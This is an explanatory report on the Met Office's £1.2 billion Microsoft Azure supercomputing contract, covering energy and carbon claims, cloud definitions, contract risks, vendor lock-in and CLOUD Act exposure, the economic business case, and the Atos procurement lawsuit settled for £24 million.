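Neither Sheppard's announcement nor Lawrence's slides give the new machines' electricity use, but the processors' power ratings allow a rough estimate. AMD rates its 64-core Milan processors at 225 to 280 watts, and 1.8 million cores would require about 28,000 of them. The processors alone would then draw 6 to 8 megawatts at full load, more than the old machines drew in total. Even if memory, networking and cooling raised the figure to 10 megawatts, each calculation would need about half as much electricity as before.

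The Cray EX is liquid-cooled, as ITPro noted in 2021. Liquid carries heat away from the chips much better than air does, which saves electricity on fans and lets engineers pack the processors close together.

Sheppard promised that the supercomputer would use 100% renewable energy and save 7,415 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its first year of operation. The announcement doesn't give a baseline for that saving. Divided by the old machines' yearly electricity use, the saving is about 160 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is in the normal range for British grid electricity in recent years. So the whole saving could come from treating the new supply as carbon-free, without any gain in efficiency. Companies that promise renewable power usually mean that they buy enough of it over a year to match their electricity use, while their data centres still draw on the ordinary grid. In the Met Office's annual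 report, Endersby says the service is "already delivering more efficient and sustainable operations".

The system's CPUs also use far more electricity than GPUs would for the same amount of arithmetic. But scientific software "hasn't fully caught up" with GPUs, as a speaker put it in the Met Office's *AI factories for a climate ready world*. A GPU machine would be of little use to the Met Office until its models could run on GPUs.

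### How cloudy is it?

The most widely used definition of cloud computing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which published it in 2011. It lists five features:

- On-demand self-service: customers can get computing when they want it without dealing with the provider's staff.
- Broad network access: they can use it remotely from ordinary devices.
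- Resource pooling: the provider serves several users from a common stock of machines.
- Rapid elasticity: the amount of computing can grow and shrink quickly with demand.
- Measured service: the provider meters what each customer uses.

| Feature | Cray supercomputers | Data cluster, as planned | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand self-service | For jobs, but not for extra machines | Yes | Yes, for approved users |
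| Broad network access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resource pooling | Only among the Met Office and its partners | Yes | Probably |
| Rapid elasticity | No | Yes, while Azure has spare machines | Yes, for storage |
| Measured service | Partly | Yes | Probably, though users no longer see a cost |

Network access is an easy test to pass, since scientists have used supercomputers remotely for decades. Elasticity is much harder, and the Crays fall short because they have about 1.8 million cores regardless of demand. The Met Office can rent ordinary Azure machines for some kinds of extra work, but it can't temporarily add a fifth Cray.

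Although the Crays are dedicated to one customer, they fit NIST's description of a "private" cloud fairly well, apart from their fixed size. A private cloud serves a single organisation, whose teams share the machines, and an outside company may own and run it.

The evidence on metering is mixed. ITPro's *Met Office hails huge efficiency gains in first year of cloud supercomputing* reports that Microsoft's Erin Chapple said in 2026 that the platform has telemetry, or automatic monitoring, built in as standard. But outside researchers who apply to use Monsoon don't have to state any costs or units of use, according to UKRI's *Applying to use high performance computing services*. The new archive has also dropped the column that showed users what their stored data cost. Microsoft may well meter everything, but these scientists don't see the kind of bill an ordinary cloud customer gets.

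The planned data cluster is much closer to ordinary cloud computing. Lawrence called it a "cloud native solution" and described the archive as "built in Azure", but used neither phrase for the supercomputers. The Met Office hadn't insisted on a cloud and was "open to variety of delivery modes". Lawrence's last slide forecast the use of cloud but said its extent remained unclear.

Ewen now calls the system "the only truly cloud-integrated scientific supercomputer". "Cloud-integrated" is more accurate than "cloud supercomputer", because it can describe dedicated machines connected to a cloud. Sheppard described the same arrangement in 2021 as a "blend of dedicated and public cloud services". The forecasts run on the dedicated part.

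## What must Microsoft deliver, and what are the risks of depending on it?

By 2021 the Met Office was finding it hard to keep supercomputers on its own site. Lawrence gave four reasons for a new approach: getting enough electricity to the site was difficult, the electrical and cooling plant was ageing, the Met Office was stuck on a "procurement conveyor belt", and it wanted to stop running infrastructure.

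The Met Office replaced its supercomputer about every five years because the hardware had a short life. Lawrence told a conference covered by HPCwire that each replacement took about two years to buy and another year to bring into operation. Staff therefore spent about three of every five years getting the next machine. They bought the archive and the cluster for data-heavy jobs separately.

The Met Office chose a cloud service because it wanted to stop running its own supercomputers. It could have kept running them in a new building with a larger electricity supply, which would have solved the power and cooling problems, and a longer contract would have meant replacing them less often. The decision was partly about what kind of organisation it wanted to be. "We don't consider ourselves an HPC center," Lawrence said at the same conference. Charles Ewen has since admitted that engineers find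 it hard to give up things they are proud of, but said the work had grown until "you just can't do it all", according to the Met Office's *Cloud collaboration powering real-time weather intelligence*.

### What the contract covers

The Met Office signed the contract with Microsoft Limited, Microsoft's UK company, on 9 April 2021. It covers ten years of service, from 2022 to 2032, and is worth £1.03 billion before VAT, according to the Met Office's award notice, *Supercomputing 2020+* (2021). The Met Office can extend it by up to two years if it gets the approvals and funding.

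The fullest public description comes from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which oversaw the Met Office at the time. Its most senior civil servant had to confirm that the project was a proper use of public money. According to that assessment, BEIS's *Met Office Supercomputing 2020+ Programme* (2023), Microsoft must provide:

- Generation 1, with six times the old capacity, in 2023/24
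- Generation 2 in 2027/28, with a target of three times the capacity of Generation 1
- data centres, including power, cooling, networking and security
- more storage and more computing for scientific analysis
- support at all hours for the whole term

Microsoft also promised to spend more than £45 million over the ten years on UK skills and on cutting carbon.

BEIS calls the deal a "fixed price, fixed outcome agreement". Microsoft gets an agreed sum for an agreed result and must cover any extra costs itself. In the trade magazine Partnerships Bulletin, Jarvis (2021) quotes Jeremy Brittenden, a lawyer who worked on the deal, as saying that the Met Office is buying the service "on an availability basis". Public bodies often pay for privately run hospitals and roads this way. They pay while the building or road is fit for use, however few people use it, and deduct money when it is unfit.

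### Who bears which risk

| Risk | Who bears most of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises | Microsoft | BEIS says the supplier has "fully accepted" general economic risk |
| Late hardware | Both, in unknown proportions | Generation 1 was more than a year late, and any penalty is not public |
| Breakdowns | Microsoft for repairs, forecast users for the consequences | Payment depends on availability, according to Brittenden |
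| Obsolescence | Microsoft, at the midpoint | The award notice includes new hardware after five years |
| Changing scientific needs | Mostly the Met Office | The contract fixes the outcome in advance |

The fixed price has probably been valuable already. UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth in the three years after the signing, and a contract linked to inflation would have passed much of that increase on to the Met Office. But the fixed price covers only Microsoft's part of the programme. The Met Office set aside another £192 million for work such as expanding its network of weather instruments and upgrading the systems that process model output, and it must bear any cost increases there itself.

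A fixed price also gives Microsoft a reason to meet its obligations as cheaply as it can. This matters most for Generation 2, because nobody in 2021 could know what a good supercomputer would cost in 2027. Brittenden told Jarvis that one of the hardest parts of the deal was getting value for money from a complete replacement when technology was changing so fast. To address this, the deal includes a market check, which according to Lawrence lets the Met Office compare Microsoft's offer with what else is available before the replacement. It is not public what happens if the offer compares badly, and the check would be of little use if the Met Office could not refuse the offer or renegotiate.

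Late hardware is the only risk that has clearly happened. BEIS expected Generation 1 in the financial year that ended in March 2024, but the forecasts did not move to it until May 2025. BEIS blamed the pandemic's effect on chip factories in Asia. Its assessment mentions "interventions" by the Met Office, BEIS, the Cabinet Office and the government's purchasing body to manage the delay. The Met Office also had to keep its ageing Crays running for longer. If the Met Office pays only for a working service, Microsoft may have lost income during the delay, but the payment schedule is not public.

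The delay also affects Generation 2. If the replacement arrives in 2027/28 as planned, Generation 1 will have run the forecasts for only two to three years. If Microsoft installs it later, the company gets more use out of the existing machines and can buy newer chips, but the Met Office waits longer for its extra capacity. In 2021 Lawrence put the upgrade between about 2027 and 2030.

Deductions for breakdowns can't do much to compensate the public. The contract price averages about £283,000 a day over ten years. Even a full day's payment would be tiny compared with the damage from a severe storm that arrived without a proper warning. The deductions do give Microsoft a reason to prevent faults, but the four systems in two data centres are the more important protection.

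The Met Office is most exposed if its scientific needs change. It defined the sixfold increase in terms of its existing forecasting work, so Microsoft could meet the agreed outcome and still not supply what scientists need if they later want a very different kind of computing. According to the Met Office, Ewen says Azure gives it "the flexibility to make those choices", including about machine learning. But BEIS's assessment doesn't include a price for extra machines, and the Met Office would be negotiating that price with a supplier it can't easily leave.

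### Leaving with exabytes of data

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in cloud computing was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud computing and storage, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

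The CMA found two main kinds of obstacle to switching cloud providers. Cloud companies charged "egress fees" for moving data out, which fell hardest on customers who stored a lot of data relative to their total spending. The other obstacles were technical, because each provider's services work differently and staff who know one cloud can't simply apply their skills to another.

These findings concern shared computing that customers use on demand, so they apply only loosely to the four Crays. They apply much more closely to the archive. At a hypothetical fee of 2 pence a gigabyte, moving out the 4 exabytes expected by 2032 would cost £80 million.

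The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal label that lets it impose rules on a company. In March 2026 its board chose to accept voluntary changes instead. Microsoft's promises are in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026):

- UK customers who leave Azure, or stop using one of its services, can take their data out of its UK data centres free of charge.
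- They have 180 days to do it, up from 60.
- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost price to move data between them.
- Microsoft will write the rules on fees into its UK customers' contracts and connect its data centres directly to those of AWS and Google.

Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called this "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach", according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. By October both companies had dropped the fees for customers who leave, but the CMA wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation, according to The Next Web's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). On 19 November it began collecting evidence from software developers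 on some of the technical obstacles, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

Free transfers would help the Met Office, if the new terms apply to a contract that it negotiated separately in 2021. But moving 4 exabytes within 180 days would require a steady 2,000 gigabits a second. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, it would take ten years, as long as the contract. The Met Office could copy the data gradually at cost price, but it would then have to pay for two archives for years. It could also delete much of the data, or have it carried out on physical storage.

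The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, such as Windows, Office and its databases, and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft objects that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them. The status would impose no duties by itself, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The case has little bearing on the supercomputer, because Cray EX machines run a version of Linux.

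In other ways the Met Office is less tied to Azure than a typical cloud customer. Both the Unified Model and LFRic have run on ARCHER2, which is not a Microsoft system. If the archive moved again, the Met Office could connect MOOSE to the new one, and most of the researchers' programs would still work. The old tape archive wasn't easy to leave either, since it combined Oracle's hardware with IBM's software.

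Few of the exit terms are public. The award notice gives the end of the term and the option of two more years. Neither the notice nor BEIS's assessment covers the cost of ending the contract early, the help Microsoft must give a successor, or how long Microsoft must keep the data available after the contract ends. These terms matter more than egress fees, because a customer with no right to an orderly handover has little choice but to renew.

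If it still takes two years to buy a supercomputer and one to start it up, the Met Office will have to begin looking for a successor by 2029, or by 2031 if the contract is extended in full. The long contract means it buys supercomputers less often, but the next purchase will be harder because it will include moving the archive.

In 2026 the Met Office gave Microsoft a separate, much smaller support contract without competition, saying that Microsoft was the "only provider able to supply as OEM", meaning as the original maker of the product. This is a normal and often unavoidable reason, and the Met Office will be able to give it again for not holding a competition in 2032 if it has built enough of its work around Azure.

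### Keeping the skills

A customer that stops running supercomputers may also lose the expertise to buy and evaluate them. After ten years, most of the people who ran the Crays will have retired or moved to other work, and the Met Office could be relying on Microsoft to assess the quality of Microsoft's own service.

The Met Office says the arrangement "sustains institutional knowledge" because its engineers work alongside Microsoft's. This claim has some merit. When the 10 km global model ran too slowly on the old Crays, people who understood both the model and the machine's internal network found the solution. A joint team can still solve such problems, provided the Met Office's members can see enough of how the machine works.

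But a joint team also makes it harder to tell which organisation holds the knowledge. The Met Office uses AWS for some of its work, and Holly Ellis, a director at AWS, said of the engineers there that "it's hard to distinguish between who is AWS and who's Met Office". Ellis meant this as praise, but it would be less welcome when a contract ends and the supplier's engineers leave.

The skills that matter most for the Met Office's independence from Microsoft are probably adapting its models to new hardware and writing good performance tests. It needs to adapt the models for its own science, whoever owns the machines. It will also need performance tests for the market check before Generation 2, which gives it a practical reason to keep experts who don't work for Microsoft. People who can run cooling pumps and replace failed processors are easier to hire back.

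### Faults shared across Azure

Having two data centres protects the forecasts against a local accident. But both are part of Azure, and a fault in their shared software could affect both at once.

Azure had a fault of this kind on 29 October 2025. An error in the settings of Azure Front Door, the entry point for many web applications, began to cause trouble at 15:45 UTC. Microsoft noticed within 20 minutes and resolved the problem by midnight, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Says It's Recovering From Global Cloud Outage* (2025) reported that Azure's status page at one point showed network problems in every region of the world. Heathrow Airport's website and Vodafone had problems, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Azure's Services Restored After Global Outage* (2025). The websites of NatWest and M&S went offline for a time, according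 to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Azure Suffers Global Outage*.

None of these reports lists the Met Office among those affected. Its forecasts had been running on Azure for five months by then, and ITPro has reported 100% availability for critical work over the first year, which included the outage, so the forecasts almost certainly kept running. The design would lead one to expect this, since Front Door directs visitors to websites and does not handle traffic between the processors inside a Cray.

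Other shared faults could do more harm. If Azure's login system failed, for example, operators might be unable to control jobs at either site, and a faulty update to its storage software could cut the models off from their data. It is not publicly known how far the Met Office's systems depend on these shared services. Ewen stresses the advantage of connecting the supercomputer to Azure's other services. A dedicated machine can be well insulated from the rest of a cloud, but the more closely the Met Office connects it to those services, the more of Azure's faults it will share.

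The Met Office's use of AWS is only a partial safeguard. AWS had a major failure a week before Azure did. If a product needs both clouds to reach the public, a fault in either one can stop it.

### A US company and US law

Microsoft Limited is a British company with an office in Reading, but it belongs to a US corporation. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities with the right legal order can require US companies to hand over data the companies control, even if it is stored abroad.

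The usual reply to concerns about depending on Microsoft is that the data is in Britain, though this wasn't certain at the start. The tender required only half of the computing capability to be in the UK, according to the minister Solloway (2021) in *Met Office*, and the Met Office considered putting some of it abroad to use greener electricity. Jarvis reported that this was only ever likely to suit research, because of the Met Office's work for defence and aviation. Both data centres ended up in southern England, and Computer Weekly understands that all the Met Office's operational data centres are in the UK.

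Keeping the data in Britain protects it against some risks, such as a foreign court ordering the seizure of the machines. It doesn't remove the risk from the CLOUD Act, which depends on who controls the data. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, told a French Senate hearing that the company "cannot guarantee" that it will never hand French citizens' data to US authorities, TechCentral.ie reported. Microsoft also told the Scottish Police Authority that it couldn't guarantee data sovereignty for Microsoft 365, its office software, according to Computer Weekly. Both statements concern other services, but the same law applies to the Met Office's.

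Cloud companies say the danger is exaggerated. In a statement the Home Office quoted in a parliamentary answer, AWS said US law doesn't give investigators "unfettered access" and covers only evidence about crimes within US jurisdiction. It also advised customers to encrypt their data. Encryption protects an archive well if only the customer holds the keys, but it is less useful for a running forecast because processors normally have to work on unencrypted data.

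Most weather data would be of little interest to a US prosecutor, and the Met Office routinely shares much of it with other countries. Its work for the Ministry of Defence is more sensitive, because a request for a detailed forecast can reveal where and when forces plan to operate. How much of that work runs on Azure is not public. Microsoft offers "dedicated protections for data sovereignty", according to ITPro, and sells a version of Azure that customers can run on their own premises without a connection to Microsoft, though running everything that way would bring back the work the Met Office wanted to give up. The Met Office has not said which of these protections it uses.

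Losing the service would be far worse than losing some data. The US government can restrict what US companies supply to foreign organisations, for example by putting those organisations on its "entity list". It is very unlikely to do this to the Met Office, which is the weather service of a close ally and exchanges observations with the US. But if it did, or if a wider dispute interrupted Microsoft's support, the forecasts would be at risk within hours or days.

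The Met Office has depended on single foreign suppliers before. Its last three machines all came from Cray, another US company, and almost any large supercomputer it could buy today would also use processors designed in the US. But the Met Office owned the Cray machines, kept them in its own building and had staff who knew how to run them. If Cray had withdrawn its support, the Met Office could probably have kept forecasting for months while spare parts lasted. Under the present contract, Microsoft has the machines, the buildings and most of the operators.

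The government doesn't appear to have studied this closely. In March 2026 the minister Murray (2026) said in *Digital Service Providers* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data. Murray pointed to UK organisations' duties under data protection law, but that law protects personal data, which a weather forecast generally doesn't contain. Eight days later another minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Digital Service Providers* that the Secretary of State had not specifically discussed the CLOUD Act or entity-list controls with Microsoft. The Met Office may have made its own assessment. The CMA says that questions of technological sovereignty are for the government to decide.

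## How was the spending justified, and how was Microsoft chosen?

The government announced on 17 February 2020, just after Storm Dennis, that it would spend up to £1.2 billion over ten years on the new supercomputer. It justified the spending by estimating what better forecasts would be worth to the country. BEIS has published only a few of these estimates, and two of the most important are inconsistent with each other. The choice of Microsoft led to a lawsuit, which the government paid £24 million to settle.

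### Where the £1.2 billion goes

The total always covered more than the computer. In 2020 the Met Office expected the supercomputing contract to cost £854 million. It planned to spend the rest on weather instruments, on making use of the new capacity and on running the programme. BEIS later gave a different split:

| | 2020 plan | Approved programme |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing contract | £854 million | £1,034 million |
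| Observations, supporting systems and other costs | Up to £346 million | £192 million |
| Allowance for optimism about costs | Not given | £12 million |
| Total | Up to £1,200 million | £1,238 million, rounded by BEIS to £1.2 billion |

The £854 million figure was an estimate made before anyone had bid. It stayed in circulation partly because Eyre, the judge in the later court case, repeated it as the estimated contract value in *Atos Services UK Limited v The Secretary of State* (2022). UKAuthority's *Met Office faces court challenge over supercomputer deal* attributes a figure of £845 million to a court document, but Eyre's judgment has £854 million, so somebody probably swapped two digits. City A.M.'s *Government to face Atos in court following spat over £845m supercomputer contract* also gives £845 million. The Financial Times rounded the contract to £850 million, according to insideHPC's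 *Atos Wins £24M Settlement over UK Met Office Weather Supercomputer Contract* (2023).

In the table, the contract grew by 21% while the money for everything else fell by about two-fifths. VAT may explain most of the change. Adding 20% to £854 million gives £1,025 million, less than 1% below the final contract value. That leaves £175 million of the £1.2 billion for everything else, which is close to BEIS's £192 million. However, the Met Office described the £1,033,729,728 in its award notice as excluding VAT. Either that description is wrong or Microsoft's price was about £180 million above the estimate. A real increase would be worrying if it reduced spending on instruments and processing systems, because improving these helps to turn extra computing into better forecasts.

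### The options

BEIS says the outline business case compared five options, but describes only four. The capacities below are multiples of the old Crays' capacity, calculated by assuming that the second increase always multiplies the first, as it does in Microsoft's contract.

| Option | Length | First capacity | Second capacity | Benefits for each £1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Minimum | 5 years | Same as before | None | £3.67 |
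| Do-Minimum-Commitment (chosen) | 10 years | 6 times | 18 times | £7.69 |
| Do-Likely-Requirement | 10 years | 6 times | 24 times | Not published |
| Do-More | 10 years | 6 times | 48 times | Not published |

The last column is a benefit-cost ratio. Economists first convert future sums into present values, because people value money less the longer they have to wait for it. The Treasury's usual rate is 3.5% a year, so a benefit of £100 million in ten years' time counts as £71 million today. They then calculate:

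Benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs

Net present social value = present value of benefits − present value of costs

BEIS says it chose this option because it met the minimum capability that BEIS and the Met Office had agreed they needed, and because it "minimised investment to match likely market competition". The second reason seems to mean that they didn't want to ask for more than several companies could offer.

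The ratios support buying more than a like-for-like replacement. If the larger option costs more and has a higher ratio, the extra money must return more than £7.69 per pound. For example, suppose the like-for-like machine cost £400 million and produced £1.47 billion of benefits, while the chosen one cost £1.2 billion and produced £9.23 billion. The additional £800 million would then produce £7.76 billion, or £9.70 per pound.

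The published ratios don't show whether the Met Office should have bought more than an 18-fold increase. That depends on whether a 24-fold or 48-fold increase would also have returned several pounds for each extra pound spent. The name "Do-Likely-Requirement" suggests that planners expected the Met Office to need more than it bought.

### Do the published figures agree?

In the full business case, the estimate rose to 9 to 1, measured against doing nothing. BEIS put the net present social value at £13.74 billion "with a 25% optimism bias". Optimism bias is planners' tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs, and economists correct for it by lowering the estimated benefits, raising the estimated costs or both.

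Those two results imply costs of £1.72 billion and benefits of £15.5 billion, because if benefits are nine times costs, the net benefit of £13.74 billion is eight times costs. But the whole programme costs about £1.24 billion, and discounting should make that figure smaller.

One possible explanation is that BEIS cut the benefits by a quarter when calculating the ratio but not when calculating the net benefit. With costs of £1.24 billion, a ratio of 9 gives benefits of £11.1 billion after the cut and £14.9 billion before it. Subtracting the costs from £14.9 billion leaves £13.6 billion, within about 1% of the published £13.74 billion. However, BEIS says the published figure includes the 25% adjustment, so this explanation holds only if BEIS mislabelled it. BEIS may instead have included other costs that it doesn't list.

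The ratios of 7.69 and 3.67 cannot be recomputed because BEIS does not give the benefits or costs behind them. It also does not explain why the chosen option's ratio rose from 7.69 to 9, though those two figures come from different stages and may have different baselines.

The allowance for cost overruns is only 1%, or £12 million. That would be far too small for an ordinary computing project, but Microsoft's fixed price covers most of the spending. The £12 million is about 6% of the £192 million that the Met Office has to control itself, which is still a rather small allowance for a decade of work on instruments and software.

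None of this weakens the basic case for having a supercomputer. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 9 to 1, the benefits could be 88% lower than estimated and still exceed the costs. The case for this particular size depends on much smaller differences, and the missing ratios would be the best evidence on those.

### Turning forecasts into pounds

BEIS hasn't published its economic models, which it says government and industry experts helped to develop. The best public guide to the usual methods is *The economic value of the Met Office* (2024) by London Economics, a consultancy that the Met Office hired to value all its work from 2024 to 2033.

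Many of the study's estimates count avoided costs. Suppose storms would cause £500 million of damage in a year without warnings. If warnings let people prevent 5% of the damage, and the Met Office deserves half the credit, its forecasts are worth £12.5 million that year. The damage is fairly easy to measure afterwards, but the share prevented and the share credited to the Met Office are much harder to establish, and doubling either doubles the estimated benefit.

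London Economics valued the public's everyday use of forecasts by asking people what they would pay for them. According to the Met Office, the average answer was £20 to £23 a year, or more than £1 billion a year across the population. People rarely have to pay for a public forecast, so their answers are hypothetical. To value forecasts for businesses, the consultants estimated how much the weather affects each industry and how far firms act on forecasts.

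Aviation accounts for 22% of the total, helping people limit and adapt to climate change for 21%, value to the public for 21% and other businesses for 19%. Preventing deaths in cold weather accounts for 3.4%, and avoiding flood and storm damage for only 1.4%. In money terms, more efficient flight paths seem to matter more than protection from storms and floods, because they save a little fuel on a very large number of flights. Ministers and the Met Office nevertheless talked a great deal about storms and flood defences when they announced the supercomputer.

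London Economics put the Met Office's benefits at £52.6 billion and its cost to the public at £2.8 billion, a ratio of 18.8 to 1. That ratio covers the whole organisation, so it isn't evidence of the supercomputer's return. GMAL's company blog post *AI supercomputers and Storm Dennis* gives a similar figure for the new machine, £19 per pound, and attributes it to BEIS. This is about twice the ratio in BEIS's own later assessment.

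### How much of the benefit comes from the computer?

A forecast needs observations, a computer and people who understand the atmosphere. London Economics treats each as essential, with a minimum level below which the Met Office couldn't provide its services at all. This is realistic, but it makes the credit hard to divide. Most of the £52.6 billion would be lost without the supercomputer, and the same is true of the observations and the scientists, so crediting each with everything that would be lost without it would count the same money three times.

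The estimated return depends on what the new supercomputer is compared with. BEIS's figure of 9 to 1 compares it with having no supercomputer, so the benefits include keeping the existing forecasts going as well as improving them. A comparison with a like-for-like replacement would be less generous, because it would count only the improvement. The old Crays were due to reach the end of their lives in late 2022, so doing nothing would eventually have meant losing most of the service, which no government was likely to choose.

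BEIS evidently didn't attribute all the benefits to the computer, though. London Economics' total averages more than £5 billion a year. If BEIS had attributed all of that to a like-for-like machine for five years, the ratio of benefits to costs would have been in the tens, even at a cost of several hundred million pounds. BEIS's ratio of 3.67 to 1 is far lower, so it must have attributed a fairly small share to the machine or used a stricter baseline.

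London Economics also valued a hypothetical "basic" Met Office, which would provide core forecasts and aviation services at lower quality. It would produce £22.4 billion of benefits at a cost of £2.3 billion. The existing Met Office adds £30.2 billion of benefits for about £0.5 billion more, or roughly £60 per extra pound. This ratio is far too high to guide decisions about buying computers. Cutting back to a basic service would save taxpayers little, because the Met Office would lose its commercial income as well as its extra costs. £12 billion of the extra benefit comes from the Met Office's climate research centre, which the basic service would close and which has many costs besides computing.

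### The uncertainty about climate benefits

Climate work supplies about a fifth of the estimated benefits but 55% of the uncertainty, because published estimates of the value of climate information vary widely. Without the climate benefits, the total would still be £40.6 billion, or about £14.50 per pound spent. London Economics believes the true benefits are more likely to be above its central estimates than below them. It left out defence and most benefits abroad, which supports that view.

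The business case for the previous supercomputer also relied heavily on climate. The government gave the Met Office £97 million for the Crays, which were meant to enable £2 billion of benefits between 2016 and 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Office's new supercomputer to deliver £2bn of socio-economic benefits*. Chris Hope, a policy modeller at Cambridge, contributed a study of climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide. He estimated that better information about one of its main components would be worth $590 billion worldwide. He put the Crays' benefit to the UK at just under £1 billion, because they would improve the chance of getting that information sooner, as Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling* reports.

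That is a reasonable way to value research, but nobody can check the result against sales or storm damage. It depends on how much sooner the answer comes and on whether governments act on it. The Met Office also claims this kind of benefit for its climate programme, which it says produced £1.9 billion of benefits from £57.6 million of spending in 2018 to 2021, when its scientists were running their models on the Crays. Adding that to the Crays' £2 billion could count some of the same knowledge twice.

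### What has been evaluated since

In April 2025 the Met Office hired London Economics again, for £65,612, this time to work on the new supercomputer. According to the Met Office's notice (2025), the consultants were to review the expectations in its business case and design a way of monitoring each promised benefit. They also had to address how far the Met Office could "robustly" attribute benefits to the machine. The Met Office suggested several methods, including working out what would have happened without the machine, tracking how customers use forecasts, and collecting case studies.

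The contract covered planning the measurements, not the evaluation itself. It began a month before the forecasts moved to Azure, which left little time to fill any gaps in the data from the old machines. BEIS said in 2022 that the Met Office was already reporting benefits every quarter, and the 2025 notice mentions existing monitoring data, so there was at least some data for comparison. The resulting reports were for the Met Office's managers and government departments, and there was no mention of publishing them. In August 2026, the Met Office's public list of economic research included three evaluations, none specifically about the supercomputer.

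ARCHER2 enabled more than £4.2 billion of benefits over five years, or £8.30 for every pound of public funding, according to London Economics' evaluation, *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026). UKRI's *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation, Nov 2025* (2025) notes that the consultants compared ARCHER2 with two alternatives. The result is close to the 9 to 1 that BEIS expected from the Met Office's machine, but this may be a coincidence, because ARCHER2 serves researchers in many fields. The evaluation does show that a government body can commission and publish a study of a single supercomputer's benefits.

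### The tender

The Met Office consulted possible suppliers twice before inviting bids. Two of its managers told Jarvis that it delayed the competition partly because the market was changing quickly. It then used a procedure called competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses proposals with the bidders before asking for final offers. It held the four rounds of bidding remotely because of the pandemic, and the process took 14 months from the first notice to the signed deal.

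Quality counted for 60% of the score, total cost for 30% and legal terms for 10%. This weighting is defensible for a service that has to produce forecasts on time every day, though it allows a more expensive bid to win.

The award notice records three tenders, but Eyre and BEIS count only two final tenders, from Microsoft and the French IT company Atos. The third bidder probably left in an earlier round. Atos submitted its final bid in November 2020, with answers to more than 450 technical questions, and learned in January 2021 that the Met Office had rejected it as "non-compliant", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft awarded £1.2 billion UK Met Office supercomputing contract*. That left Microsoft as the only eligible bidder. Microsoft had already submitted its final price by then, so it had at least set that price believing a competitor might undercut it.

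Atos sued BEIS and the Met Office, saying Microsoft's bid had scored lower on quality, cost more and left the Met Office with more commercial risk. If that is true, Atos would almost certainly have won on the published weightings had it not been excluded. According to Data Center Dynamics, the government replied that Microsoft had made the "most economically advantageous" offer and that it couldn't accept a bid with scores of zero, even if Atos had done better in some areas. The full scores and Atos's price are not public.

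### The meaning of "architecturally equivalent"

Atos's zeros were for a small part of the purchase. Besides the main supercomputers, the Met Office wanted two test systems and a development system, a smaller machine where programmers could adapt their software. The tender required all three to be "architecturally equivalent" to the main system. Atos proposed a development system with Intel's Ice Lake processors and a first main system with the newer Sapphire Rapids. The Met Office decided that the two were not equivalent and gave Atos 0 out of 5 in three categories.

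Atos probably wanted to use Ice Lake because Intel didn't launch Sapphire Rapids until January 2023, after the old Crays had been due to retire. The two types of chip can run much of the same software, but they use different generations of memory, and programs may run at different speeds on them.

That difference mattered to the Met Office because weather models have to finish within a strict time limit, and programmers who tune a model on one processor may have to tune it again on another. The Met Office's evaluators had reached a conclusion about how much time the mismatch would add, which Eyre called a significant part of their assessment. However, the tender said the development system was for "initial porting work", the first stage of adapting software to the new machine. Programmers can do much of that on a similar chip and leave the final tuning until the main machine arrives.

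The legal argument was about a few sentences in the tender. One sentence required equivalence, and the next two set out detailed requirements. For example, the machine had to be big enough to run one copy of a global forecasting test. The parties disagreed about whether meeting each detailed requirement was enough to be equivalent, or whether a bidder also had to satisfy a broader requirement that the tender didn't spell out. Both sides accepted that "architecturally equivalent" had no established technical meaning.

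Atos argued that the Met Office had applied undisclosed requirements and should have asked for clarification before rejecting the whole bid. The government said it had read its requirement correctly and scored the bid accordingly. The Met Office could have avoided much of the dispute by stating which differences between processors it would accept, but Atos could also have asked, during months of dialogue, whether a different processor would be a problem.

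In January 2022 Eyre ruled on what expert witnesses could tell the court. Atos wanted them to answer 17 questions, and Eyre allowed seven. Experts could explain the processors and how they differed, but only the judge could decide whether the systems were equivalent. The court wouldn't rescore the bids. Atos had to show either a clear and important error or that a reasonably well-informed and careful bidder wouldn't have understood the requirement as the Met Office did. The second argument looks stronger because the term had no settled meaning.

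### The lawsuit and the settlement

Atos appears to have filed its claim early in 2021. Data Center Dynamics gives the date as February, the court's case number, HT-2021-000038, suggests a filing early in the year, and the Met Office recorded the challenge in its accounts for the year that ended in March 2021. But ITPro's *“Botched government procurement” leads to £24 million Atos settlement* puts the filing a month after the contract award, which would be May 2021. The claim held up the contract until the court allowed the Met Office to sign it.

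A nine-day trial was due to start on 9 May 2022 but never took place. Data Center Dynamics reported that the parties had settled before that date, but the Met Office's accounts date the settlement to 10 June. The terms were confidential at first, but in October BEIS disclosed in its annual report that Atos had received £24 million, with no admission of liability. BEIS paid £20.7 million and the Met Office £3.3 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The payment equals 2.3% of the contract's value and doesn't appear in BEIS's breakdown of the £1.2 billion.

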